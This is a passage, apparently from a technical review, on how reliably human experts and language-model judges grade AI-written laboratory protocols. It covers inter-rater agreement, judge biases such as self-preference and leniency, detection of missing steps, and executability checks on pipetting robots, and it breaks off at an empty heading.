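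In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked ten models to work out the mechanism of a chemical reaction by choosing a series of experiments. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently graded 60 samples of the models' written reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The two researchers' grades for how well the models predicted experimental results had a correlation of 0.65 across single samples and 0.94 across the models' averages.

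The correlation for the models' experimental design, however, fell from 0.73 to 0.60 after averaging. The uncertainty range for the 0.60 figure runs from −0.26 to 0.91, so ten models were too few to support a firm conclusion. The same caution applies to ProtoPilot's results, which cover only seven systems.

### Reliability of a panel and of one grader

In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), eight materials scientists, most of them master's students, independently graded 20 model-written recipes for making materials. They gave each recipe 1 to 5 points on seven criteria. The paper reports the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the panel's average score, and separately for the three graders from the institution with the highest average confidence.

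A panel's average is more reliable than one person's score, so these figures don't show how far one grader can be trusted. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* graders, the reliability of a single grader is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). The last two columns give the converted values.

| Criterion | Average of all eight | Average of the confident three | One of the eight | One of the three |
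|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Feasible in a laboratory | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The larger panel's figure for materials is higher, 0.80 against 0.61, because it averages eight graders instead of three. Kim and colleagues interpret the difference as better consensus, but the single-grader figures are almost the same. The −0.58 for feasibility corresponds to only −0.05 for a single grader, so the eight graders did not agree at all about which recipes were feasible, but they didn't hold opposite views either.

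The low agreement on feasibility is discouraging because that criterion comes closest to measuring whether a protocol would work. Differences in how harshly the graders scored can't explain it, because this type of ICC ignores them. The graders may have been working too far outside their own fields, although 20 recipes is a small sample.

Evaluations of other AI output for research also find weak agreement. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 75 "skills", packages of instructions that help AI agents do medical research. The ICC was 0.30, and the experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared an AI agent's work with and without skills. Skills raised the experts' average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts typically differed by 0.67 points on the same piece of work. The ICC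 was −0.15, and the paper presents its findings as exploratory.

### Agreement without independent grading

Some studies report much higher agreement, but their experts didn't grade independently. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts reviewed a language model's assessments of generated protocols, with the model's verdicts and reasons in front of them. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was between 0.90 and 0.95 for detail, structure and correctness. It is easier to agree that someone else's assessment is reasonable than to reach the same one separately. The experts in *BioMARS 2.0* likewise confirmed scores that software had helped to produce.

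In *LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025), eleven materials scientists annotated 80 synthesis procedures from 36 papers and scored how well language models had extracted them. The scientists cross-checked each other's work and settled ambiguous terms by consensus. This improved the answer key, but it doesn't show how closely they would have agreed if they had worked independently. They also judged whether an extraction was faithful to the paper, not whether the procedure was scientifically sound.

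To check the automatic scores in the LabCompiler study, Li and colleagues had two experts independently score each sampled answer with the same rubric. Neither expert knew which model had written the answer or what score it had already received.

Experts can also agree that a task is good without agreeing on how to grade the answers. Two biologists could both call "Write a protocol for a glycerol stock" an excellent task, then give very different marks to an answer that omits the glycerol. The favourable ratings that Liu and colleagues report for LifeSciBench are ratings of the tasks, so they don't measure whether experts agree on grading.

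Benchmarks often remove contested tasks before anyone grades an answer. LifeSciBench required each task to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. Sivakumar and colleagues also kept only tasks that reviewers rated highly. These filters make the scores easier to defend but make the benchmark less like ordinary laboratory work, where good scientists often disagree about what to do next. Graders probably agree more on the remaining tasks than they would on a random sample of real requests.

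### Why experts differ

Expert graders sometimes disagree because their labs have different habits that all work. A grader whose lab stores bacteria in 15% glycerol may deduct points for 25%, while one whose lab uses 25% may deduct points for 15%. Such a disagreement shows that the rubric should accept both concentrations. Averaging the two scores would wrongly leave each recipe with a deduction.

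Differences in severity are mostly noise. Kim and colleagues asked experts to check recipes extracted from published papers. Some ignored small inconsistencies in equipment names, while others deducted points for them. The average correctness score was 4.7 out of 5, but the ICC was only 0.26. Severity does no harm when every grader scores every system, because a harsh grader lowers all the scores equally, but it matters a great deal when different people grade different systems or when a protocol has to reach a fixed pass mark.

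Graders also make different assumptions about the reader. The one-line glycerol protocol is fine for an experienced microbiologist but useless to a new student, so one grader can be right to give it a 5 and another a 2. Lederbauer and colleagues note that experts may fill in plausible details when a description is vague. Graders disagree here because the question is incomplete, and the evaluator can fix it by saying who the protocol is for.

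The graders' specialisms probably explain part of the feasibility result. The three groups in that study rated their own confidence at 1.9, 3.2 and 4.5 on average, and members of the most confident group agreed with each other far more than the whole panel did. Neither their confidence nor their agreement proves that they were right, and they all came from one institution, so they may have shared the same habits.

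The most valuable disagreements occur when one grader sees an error that another misses. Suppose three experts give the wrong-temperature version 95, 95 and 10 points because only one of them noticed the 73 °C. The average is 67, the median is 95, and a majority vote would pass the protocol, even though it kills the bacteria.

How many fatal errors a panel catches depends on how its verdicts are combined. If each of three experts has a 70% chance of noticing a fatal error, independently of the others, at least two will notice it 78% of the time, and at least one will notice it 97% of the time. But acting on any single objection also produces more false alarms. If each expert wrongly objects to 5% of good protocols, again independently, at least one will object to about 14% of them, and someone has to look into each case.

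Experts seem to disagree more about judgement calls than about facts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers. They disagreed completely in only 26 of 336 cases, all of which involved questions such as whether a sample was large enough or whether the results applied to African populations. When scoring a protocol, a grader can read the volume of glycerol from the text but has to judge whether a missing detail would stop someone from doing the experiment.

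A single agreement coefficient can't show why graders disagreed, so evaluators should also report what they disagreed about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, includes an invented example of such a statement, in which most disagreements concern correct answers that use unusual terms or methods.

### Remedies and their costs

An anchored scale describes what each score means, ideally with an example. For a glycerol stock protocol, "2 out of 5" might mean "gives living cells at first but won't keep them alive for years". Anchors reduce differences in how harshly graders score and make their assumptions explicit. The experts in *MedSkillAudit* had no anchors and put only 28 of the 75 skills in the same category.

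In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labelled the quality of information sources using written standards they had not helped write. On about 150 new items, their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for a second standard, just above the study's minimum of 0.67. Labelling a source is probably easier than grading a protocol, so agreement on protocols would probably be lower. The main drawback of written standards is the time experts spend writing the anchors, and badly chosen anchors can make graders agree on a mistake.

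In a calibration round, graders score a few protocols separately, then compare their results and discuss the differences. This takes perhaps an afternoon and helps them find unclear criteria. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI at work, sensibly recommends revising the rubric, not the system under test, if kappa is below 0.6. However, graders may learn to predict each other's scores. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) shows a related problem with model graders, since its researchers kept revising the rubric until the model and a human expert agreed well enough. Agreement reached this way needs to be checked on protocols that weren't used to revise the rubric.

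In adjudication, a more senior expert settles the cases on which two graders disagree. This suits errors that only one grader noticed, because the adjudicator can check that grader's objection. It takes less grading than a full third set of grades if disagreements are rare, but experts often disagree. In *MedSkillAudit*, the two experts chose different categories for 47 of the 75 skills. Adjudication also can't catch an error that both graders missed, because the error produces no disagreement to settle.

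Adding graders reduces random differences. If *r* is the reliability of one grader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The table applies it to some of the figures above. The results are approximate because the studies used different coefficients.

| Study | One grader | Average of three | Graders needed for 0.8 |
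|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, rankings of protocols | 0.24 | 0.49 | 13 |
| *MedSkillAudit*, scores | 0.30 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Kim and colleagues, feasibility, confident group | 0.44 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Kuroki and colleagues, predictions | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3 |

Averaging three graders doubles the reliability of the ProtoPilot rankings, but the result is still too low for a decision about one protocol. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 13 graders. Kim and colleagues found that experts needed an average of 23 minutes per recipe. At that speed, one person would need about 91 hours to grade the 238 protocols in the ProtoPilot comparison, and 13 people would need nearly 1,200 hours together. These reliability estimates assume that graders make independent mistakes. If all 13 had learned the same bad habit, their average would be wrong despite its high reliability.

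When comparing systems, it is usually better to use extra expert time for grading protocols for more requests than for collecting more opinions on the same ones, because differences in graders' taste and in the difficulty of the requests both average out. More requests don't help when experts are checking a single protocol that someone is about to run. Two careful readers who must explain every objection, with a third to settle disputes, are then probably a better use of the time than a dozen scores.

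## Language models as graders

A language model can grade a protocol in seconds and costs far less than a person. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model costs less than a thousandth as much as even graders with no specialist training. All the BenchBench-Protocol scores in the section on rubrics came from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. How much to trust such scores depends on the judge's knowledge and on what the evaluator gives it.

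### How a model judge works

The evaluator gives the judge model a prompt containing the original request, the protocol and grading instructions. The model returns a score, usually with reasons. If the prompt contains nothing else, the score depends on what the model has learned about biology. If the prompt includes a rubric, the model checks the protocol against criteria that someone else chose. If it includes a reference protocol, much of the grading consists of comparing the two protocols. The model can then detect that one has 37 °C where the other has 73 °C, even without information about how heat affects *E. coli*.

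The judge can grade a whole protocol at once or one criterion at a time. In the QFANG study, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reference, the generated procedure and a 100-point rubric: 40 for the core reaction, 30 for separating and purifying the product, 20 for the conditions and 10 for safety. Sivakumar and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, score each criterion separately, so that each score reflects only that criterion. They used a three-level scale to make the scores more stable. The drawback of separate criteria is that the judge doesn't assess anything outside the list.

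Most evaluators then add up or average the scores, which can hide a fatal error just as it does with human graders. Li and colleagues used a stricter rule when they had judges check whether their system had represented a protocol faithfully: one critical failure limited the score to 3 out of 5. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink of the UK AI Security Institute, describes the strictest rubric. Each score from 0 to 10 has its own requirements and includes all those of the scores below it. The judge starts at the bottom and works up until the protocol fails a requirement. A score below 5 means that something fundamental is missing and the protocol would not succeed as written.

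On a ladder for glycerol stocks, level 2 might require suitable growth conditions. The version with the wrong temperature would then score 1, however good its later steps were. Pencharz and colleagues also have the judge award partial credit for everything the protocol gets right, so this version would get a very low main score and a high secondary score.

### Two early failures

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, such as literature search and a reaction planner. Expert chemists graded answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 alone, and so did "EvaluatorGPT", a language model told to act as a teacher marking students' work. Its instructions were to consider whether each answer addressed the task and whether the reasoning was right overall.

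The chemists preferred ChemCrow for its chemistry, its reasoning and how fully it completed the tasks. EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4 alone higher, though its answers contained factual errors, because they were more fluent and looked more complete. The chemists preferred GPT-4 alone only on easier tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could recall the answer from its training data. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that doesn't understand a question well enough to answer it can't grade other answers to it.

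That conclusion holds for a judge relying only on its own knowledge, but it is weaker for one with an answer key. The key can help the judge grade answers it might not have produced itself, as a teaching assistant can mark an exam they might not have passed.

In the BioPlanner study, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the experiment, the list of allowed functions and two pseudocode versions (the reference and a model's attempt), and asked it to pick the version that better matched the description. GPT-4 chose the model's attempt in 36–44% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so it barely told the two apart.

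O'Donoghue and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the attempts were largely correct or that GPT-4 was unable to recognise errors. Their other results point towards the second, at least for the order of steps. Shuffling the function list nearly doubled the edit distance between GPT-3.5's attempts and the reference, yet GPT-4 chose those attempts 41% of the time, up from 36%. That rise could be chance, but a judge that could tell a good order from a bad one should have chosen them less often, unless most of the extra differences in order were harmless. That seems unlikely given how much the edit distance increased.

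### What has changed

Models have become much better at answering questions about laboratory work. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about fixing faulty protocols, Li and colleagues report scores of 53% for GPT-4o, 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79% for human experts. Choosing from a list of fixes is easier than noticing a fault in a protocol that looks fine, but a model that scores this well is better equipped to judge protocols than EvaluatorGPT was.

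Evaluators also give judges more information, and some test the judge before using it. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on reference procedures that they had changed in known ways. For the harmless version, they replaced names with synonyms, such as "MeOH" for methanol. For the faulty versions, they replaced a key reagent with a chemically nonsensical one, swapped two critical steps, or did both.

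| Procedure | Score from the GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|
| Reference with harmless rewordings | 90.5 |
| Reference with a nonsensical reagent | 39.1 |
| Reference with two critical steps swapped | 39.7 |
| Reference with both errors | 26.8 |
| Written by QFANG | 78.2 |
| Written by GPT-5 with three examples | 67.8 |

Planted errors are a good test because the tester knows the right answer in advance and no expert has to grade anything. The harmless version matters as much as the faulty ones, since a judge that marked down every change would also give the errors low scores. The judge passed on both counts. It took off about 51 points for a single bad reagent, a change that would hardly have affected the BLEU score. Only 40 points were available for the core reaction, so the judge must have deducted points in other categories too.

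The controls also help to interpret the other scores. Liu and colleagues say that QFANG's 78.2 closely approaches the score of the reworded references. But if each procedure were either as good as a reworded reference or as bad as one with a nonsensical reagent, an average of 78.2 would mean that about a quarter of QFANG's procedures were bad, and GPT-5's 67.8 would mean that 44% of its procedures were. Real procedures vary more than that, and some probably lost points for differing from the reference even though they were equally good. The judge also penalised departures from a machine-readable format that QFANG had been trained on and GPT-5 had only seen in examples, so part of QFANG's lead may come from formatting.

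These errors were easy to catch because a nonsensical reagent is more conspicuous than a slightly wrong one, and the judge could compare the altered copy with the original procedure. The test shows that GPT-5 can find a difference and recognise that it matters. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could find the same error without a reference, which scientists usually don't have when they ask for a new protocol. The test also doesn't show how GPT-5 treats valid alternatives, because the harmless version changed only names. It didn't substitute an equally good reagent or change the order of steps in a harmless way.

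*Tiny Moves* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its judge was shown exactly what to look for. The paper describes a system for repairing faulty descriptions of biological pathways. The judge was given the correct original, the corrupted version and the repair, and had to decide whether the planted error was still there. On 20 examples, its agreement with two biologists (Krippendorff's alpha) was nearly perfect, at 0.90 and 1.00, so it differed from them on perhaps one example.

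Li and colleagues' error-finding test was much harder, because it gave models only the faulty protocol and the errors were plausible in context. Seven leading models correctly identified the error type for 45–79% of the wrong parameters and reagents.

### Length, polish and position

Language models used as graders still tend to favor fluent answers, as EvaluatorGPT did. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, mostly about everyday questions, coding and science. They looked for pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The table shows how often several judges chose the better answer.

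| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, even the newer models did little better than chance. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. The columns can still be compared with each other, because the answers and the judge stay the same. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria than with their own.

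The rubrics the judges wrote were poor because they focused on the wrong things. In a test of five ways to generate rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human one. In one example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 over 30 years will be but gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric gives credit for correct arithmetic with an invented rate. The same problem could arise when a scientist asks how much glycerol to add without giving the volume of culture. Generating more rubrics didn't help, but adding human criteria did. Gemini 3 Flash went from 75% with two criteria to 85% with eight.

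For protocols, the obvious remedy is to have a biologist write the criteria. It also helps to tell the judge to give no credit for extra steps unless a criterion requires them.

Some judges that compare two answers side by side tend to favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, which is called position bias. If the reference always came first, a judge that picked the first answer 60% of the time without reading either would seem to prefer the reference 60% of the time, which is about the rate in the BioPlanner comparison. The evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Alternatively, they can grade each answer in its own prompt, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) does for an AI dental coach. The judges for QFANG, BenchBench-Protocol and LabCompiler also score one answer at a time.

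### Favouring their own family

Some models give higher marks to text that they or related models wrote. In the LeMat-Synth study, Lederbauer and colleagues had four models extract synthesis procedures from papers, then grade their own and one another's extractions on a 5-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash scored its own extractions 1.28 points higher than the other models'. After adjusting for the difference between human experts' ratings of Gemini's extractions and the others', a self-preference of 0.44 points remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 showed almost none, and DeepSeek-V3.2, if anything, underrated its own extractions. Self-preference therefore needs to be measured separately for each judge.

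The question matters for BenchBench-Protocol because its judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the nine models being graded, and two others came from the same family. Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks with the same instructions. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Contestant | Graded by GPT-5.6 Terra | Graded by Claude Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
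| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0% | 65.6% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6% | 54.9% | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5% | 51.3% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | +6.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5% | 33.0% | +2.5 |
| Average of all nine | 41.4% | 47.1% | +5.7 |

Claude gave all nine contestants higher scores than Terra did, and none of the nine confidence intervals for the difference includes zero, although Sivakumar and colleagues write that they saw no significant differences between the two graders. The gap was largest for Claude's own answers, at about twice the average for the other eight contestants. Part of this may be because stronger answers generally gained more from a lenient grader. The rest could mean that Claude scores its own answers too high or that Terra scores them too low, and a comparison between two models can't show which.

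The ranking hardly changed when Claude replaced Terra as grader. Claude came first under both graders, and the only changes were two swaps between neighbouring models in the lower half. The scores of Terra's own answers rose slightly less than average, which at most hints at mild self-preference. The benchmark's ranking therefore looks fairly reliable, but its scores could easily be 5 or 10 points higher with another grader.

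The two graders gave a criterion the same mark 81.2% of the time, and marks within one level of each other 99.95% of the time. The possible marks were 0, 1 and 2, so in nearly all their disagreements one grader gave partial credit and the other gave either full credit or none. Human graders would probably also disagree about whether a stock without glycerol deserves partial credit.

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. When every major family is being tested, an evaluator can average the scores of judges from different families or leave out each judge's scores for models in its own family. Self-preference doesn't always determine the ranking. The GPT-5 judge in the QFANG study ranked QFANG above GPT-5.

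### Leniency

Pencharz and colleagues asked experts to check a small sample of protocols that their judge had rated feasible. The experts downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the rubric required the protocol to name a particular component and the judge had accepted a generic description. The experts followed the rubric closely rather than applying their own standards, so they differed from the judge mostly in strictness. They checked only protocols that had passed, so the sample couldn't show whether the judge was too harsh on others. The models tested dated from 2024, and newer judges may follow such requirements better.

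An evaluator who finds a gap like this can rewrite the criterion. If the name matters, the rubric should give no credit for a generic description. Otherwise, the evaluator should remove the requirement. Pencharz and colleagues' scores correlated strongly with experts' grades only after several rounds of revision, and little of that work carried over to new tasks.

Judges also differ in severity. In the LeMat-Synth study, Gemini 3 Flash gave higher marks than the human experts on every criterion, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave lower ones. Scores for one extraction that a human annotator had accepted ranged from 3.2 to 4.9 out of 5. As with human graders, this matters most when the pass mark is fixed. If the pass mark is 70%, an answer that got 66% from Terra would fail, but it would pass with Claude if its score rose by 5.7 points, the average difference between the two judges. An evaluator who changes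 judges should regrade some old answers and adjust the pass mark.

A more dangerous kind of leniency for protocols is disregarding a broken requirement after identifying it, which Zhang and colleagues found in some judges. In one task that required complete, ready-to-use code, the judge wrote that the second answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. Such a judge could write "73 °C would kill the culture" in its comments and still give the protocol a good grade for clarity. The judge should therefore mark only the individual criteria, and a program should apply the must-pass rule.

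### Missing what is absent

A missing step can be harder for a language model judge to detect than a wrong temperature, because the error doesn't appear in the text. The judge has to compare the protocol with what it should contain, and may fill in the missing step from its knowledge of similar protocols. Pencharz and colleagues report that their judge occasionally gave credit for information that the answer didn't contain, even after they had improved the prompt.

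Recent models detect missing steps better than this suggests. In Li and colleagues' tests, seven leading models correctly identified 65–80% of the protocols with a deleted step, slightly more than for protocols with wrong parameters. However, these models had been told to look for an error. A judge asked to rate overall quality will probably miss more because it hasn't been told this.

Lessons from past errors helped LabCompiler, Li and colleagues' own system, find deleted steps. It identified 80.0% of them without such lessons and 93.8% with a memory of lessons from 400 other faulty protocols and their corrections. A laboratory could build a similar memory from its own record of failed experiments.

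A simpler precaution is to list each essential step in the rubric and have the judge quote the line that satisfies it. A program can then check that the quoted line occurs in the protocol. The judge would have no line to quote for the glycerol step in the version that omits it.

### Agreement with experts

Li and colleagues carried out the most careful audit of a protocol judge. They averaged the scores of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight biologists with three to five years of laboratory experience then blindly graded 30% of the responses, sampled evenly across models and types of task. The experts' average differed from the judges' by −1.6 to +1.8 points out of 100, depending on the task.

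The two averages are close, but they could be close even if the individual grades weren't. If the judges gave half of the protocols 20 points too many and the other half 20 too few, the averages would be the same. Li and colleagues don't report how often the judges and experts gave the same protocol the same grade. Some of the results are also closer together than the judges' and experts' averages. On protocols with planted errors, LabCompiler without its memory scored 46.9 for repairs and the best plain model scored 45.4. A judge that was equally lenient to both wouldn't affect that comparison, but other small grading errors could account for the 1.5-point lead.

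The LeMat-Synth study did compare individual grades, and it found much weaker agreement with human scores. For 59 extractions, the intraclass correlation was 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.13 for Qwen3.5 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash. The standard errors were 0.11 to 0.15, so the order of the judges is uncertain and some values are hard to distinguish from zero. Yet all four judges ranked Claude best of the four extractors, as the human experts did. Human graders can also rank systems reliably while disagreeing about single protocols.

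Claude would have cost too much to run on 81,000 papers, so Lederbauer and colleagues used DeepSeek to choose about 30,000 "high-quality" procedures out of 58,000, mainly by requiring a score above 3.25. A correlation of 0.17 gives little support for judging individual procedures this way. The selected set is probably somewhat better than the rest on average, but the selection must have excluded many good procedures.

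A model's low agreement with experts is less concerning when the experts also disagree with one another. Kuroki and colleagues averaged the grades that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave to models' reasoning about chemistry experiments. The averaged grades correlated at 0.59 with one human expert's grades and at 0.72 with the other's. The two experts' grades correlated at 0.65 with each other, so by this measure the model graders were as good as another expert.

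In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which compares AI-written research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. A judge needs no special insight to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If each expert independently sides with the consensus 70% of the time, two experts will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while a judge that always gives the consensus view will agree with each expert in 70%. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so GPT-5.5's true rate of agreement with experts could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The comparison also can't show whether the consensus was right.

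### Simple prompts and panels of judges

An evaluator who wants better agreement might try a more elaborate procedure. Dev and colleagues compared five grading procedures on four sets of expert-graded answers, including student essays and long answers about biology. In the simplest, which they call "single rubric", a model gives a score based on one prompt containing the task, the answer and the scoring scale. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, graded listed items one at a time, broke the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria, or used software to optimise the prompt.

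The single rubric did best overall. Its average error, as a share of the scoring scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders. The baselines also used single-rubric prompts, but with smaller or more specialised models, so most of this reduction must come from the stronger judge models. The comparison among the five methods is better evidence for using a simple method, because the tree of criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods and prompt optimisation often fitted the artificial practice examples too closely.

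Separate criteria could still be a good idea despite these results. A model wrote the tree of criteria in that study, and Zhang and colleagues found that models are poor at writing criteria, whereas biologists reviewed the criteria in BenchBench-Protocol. Dev and colleagues' closest method to that benchmark grades listed items one at a time. It had no consistent advantage, but it may help with smaller models or very long lists. Separate criteria also make it easy to trace lost points. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the ranking of methods could differ with current judges.

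In several cases, the single-rubric judge was as accurate as human graders without specialist training, but those comparisons involved only three people for each set of answers. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging preliminary results in an earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They found that a model judge matched experts who used the same rubrics to grade instructions for laboratory techniques, but called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions.

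Pencharz and colleagues grade each answer ten times with their judge and report the median, which removes the effect of an occasional strange grade. They can also form a panel from different model families, so that one family's preferences don't decide the result. Ten runs of a single model give less protection because they share its systematic errors. For example, a judge that always accepts a generic description will accept it in all ten runs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ones. It also cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different families can match human raters better than one large judge.

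### The glycerol protocol in front of a judge

No published test uses exactly these three versions, but the evidence supports a fairly confident prediction for a strong judge of late 2026.

| What the judge has | Wrong temperature | Missing glycerol | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rubric | Almost certainly noticed | Almost certainly noticed | May lose points unfairly |
| Rubric that covers growth temperature and glycerol | Almost certainly noticed | Very probably noticed | Accepted |
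| Rubric that covers neither, one criterion at a time | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| No rubric or reference, asked for an overall grade | Probably noticed, but the grade may not show it | Uncertain | Accepted |
| No rubric or reference, asked which step would fail | Very probably noticed | Probably noticed | Accepted |

A judge with the reference protocol can find the 73 °C error more easily than most errors in the QFANG test. The size of the deduction is harder to predict. If a rubric like QFANG's gave 20 points for conditions, a judge that followed it literally would give the wrong-temperature version about 80. If the judge deducted as heavily as GPT-5 did for the nonsensical reagent, the score would be closer to 40. A must-pass rule for growth conditions would remove this uncertainty.

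Without a reference, the 45–79% success rates for wrong parameters are probably too low for this example, because *E. coli* is the most familiar laboratory organism and 73 °C is far above its growth range. A wrong buffer concentration in a specialised protocol would be much harder to detect. In the third row, the judge would probably recognise the problem if a criterion covered it, but none does. Farrow and colleagues found the same gap in medical rubrics.

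The main risk of using a reference is that the judge will penalize a correct protocol for listing its steps in a different order. The GPT-5 judge took off about 50 points for swapping two critical steps, and nobody tested whether it would also take off points for a harmless swap. A strong judge can probably recognize that a swap is harmless when both liquids end up in the same vial, especially if the rubric allows equivalent orders.

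### When to rely on a model judge

A language model can replace an expert grader when the aim is to compare systems over many protocols, biologists have written the criteria, and experts have audited a sample of the grades. It can also check whether a protocol meets specific written requirements. There is much less reason to rely on it to judge whether a single new protocol is sound, particularly if the method is unusual or there is no reference to compare it with. An expert should still read any protocol whose failure would waste weeks of work or irreplaceable samples.

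Before relying on a judge, a laboratory should test it on its own protocols with planted errors. It could take 30 protocols that it has run successfully and make two copies of each, one with a harmless change, such as a different order of steps or another concentration that works, and one with a fatal error. The errors should be as subtle as those people in the laboratory make. The judge should grade every version separately, with the rubric it will use later and no hint that anything is wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, applies a suitably strict rule to such pairs. The judge is right only if it scores the original higher than the faulty copy, so a tie counts as a miss.

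Even if the judge catches all 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

False alarms matter too. Suppose one protocol in 20 has a fatal error, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the good protocols. Out of 1,000 protocols, it would flag 45 bad ones and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. But an expert would need to read only 140 protocols instead of 1,000, and just five of the 860 that the judge approved would contain a fatal error.

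## Testing whether a protocol can be executed

A robot's software can reject a protocol without input from an expert or a model judge. For example, it always rejects a command to draw 5 mL into a 1 mL pipette. Researchers call a protocol that passes such checks "executable", but they also use the word in other senses.

### Three meanings of executability

*Similarity to a reference* is sometimes called executability, as in SCORE's "executability metrics". A protocol that scores low on these metrics might still run well on a robot.

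To test *acceptance by an instrument's software*, a person or a language model turns the protocol into code, and a program checks whether the instrument would accept the code.

*Followability* means that a person with a certain level of training can carry out the text without guessing.

The six-step glycerol protocol is clear enough for most biologists, but no robot could run it as written. Step 5 is "Mix", and the 26 actions in the system that Li and colleagues built include five ways of mixing: pipetting up and down, vortexing, orbital shaking, stirring and inverting the tube. Whoever translates the protocol into code has to choose one. A test of the code therefore measures both the protocol and the translator, and either could cause a failure. Comparisons of protocols based on such tests should use the same translator for all of them.

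### ProtoPilot's three gates

Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoPilot and 12 other systems on 294 tasks, which they derived from 98 protocols in molecular and synthetic biology. Each system had to write code for AlphaTool, a pipetting robot from the Chinese company MGI. The code had to clear three gates:

1. *Syntax.* The code must be valid Python.
2. *Parameters.* The values in the code must match those in the written procedure for the device.
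3. *Export.* The vendor's software development kit (SDK), its library of commands for the robot, must be able to export the program. This step checks that no two items occupy the same slot on the robot's deck, that the pipette can handle every volume, and that the tubes and plates are compatible.

A program for the glycerol protocol would fail the third gate if it put the cryovials and the pipette tips in the same slot. One mistake of this kind fails the whole program.

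Jiang and colleagues also score the quality of the code out of 100. They sometimes call this the "Protocol Score", but it doesn't rate the text of the protocol. The table shows six of the 13 systems. LabScript-AI is a specialised system for writing robot scripts, and the last four are general-purpose models.

| System | Cleared all three gates | Code quality | Correct use of the SDK | Fidelity to the protocol |
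|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 95.5 | 98.2 | 94.1 |
| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 87.5 | 92.8 | 97.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35.0% | 83.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.1 | 91.5 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 82.3 | 90.6 | 97.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.1% | 84.4 | 93.6 | 98.2 |

The 11 general-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 for code quality, but none cleared the gates more than 35% of the time.

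### What the gap measures

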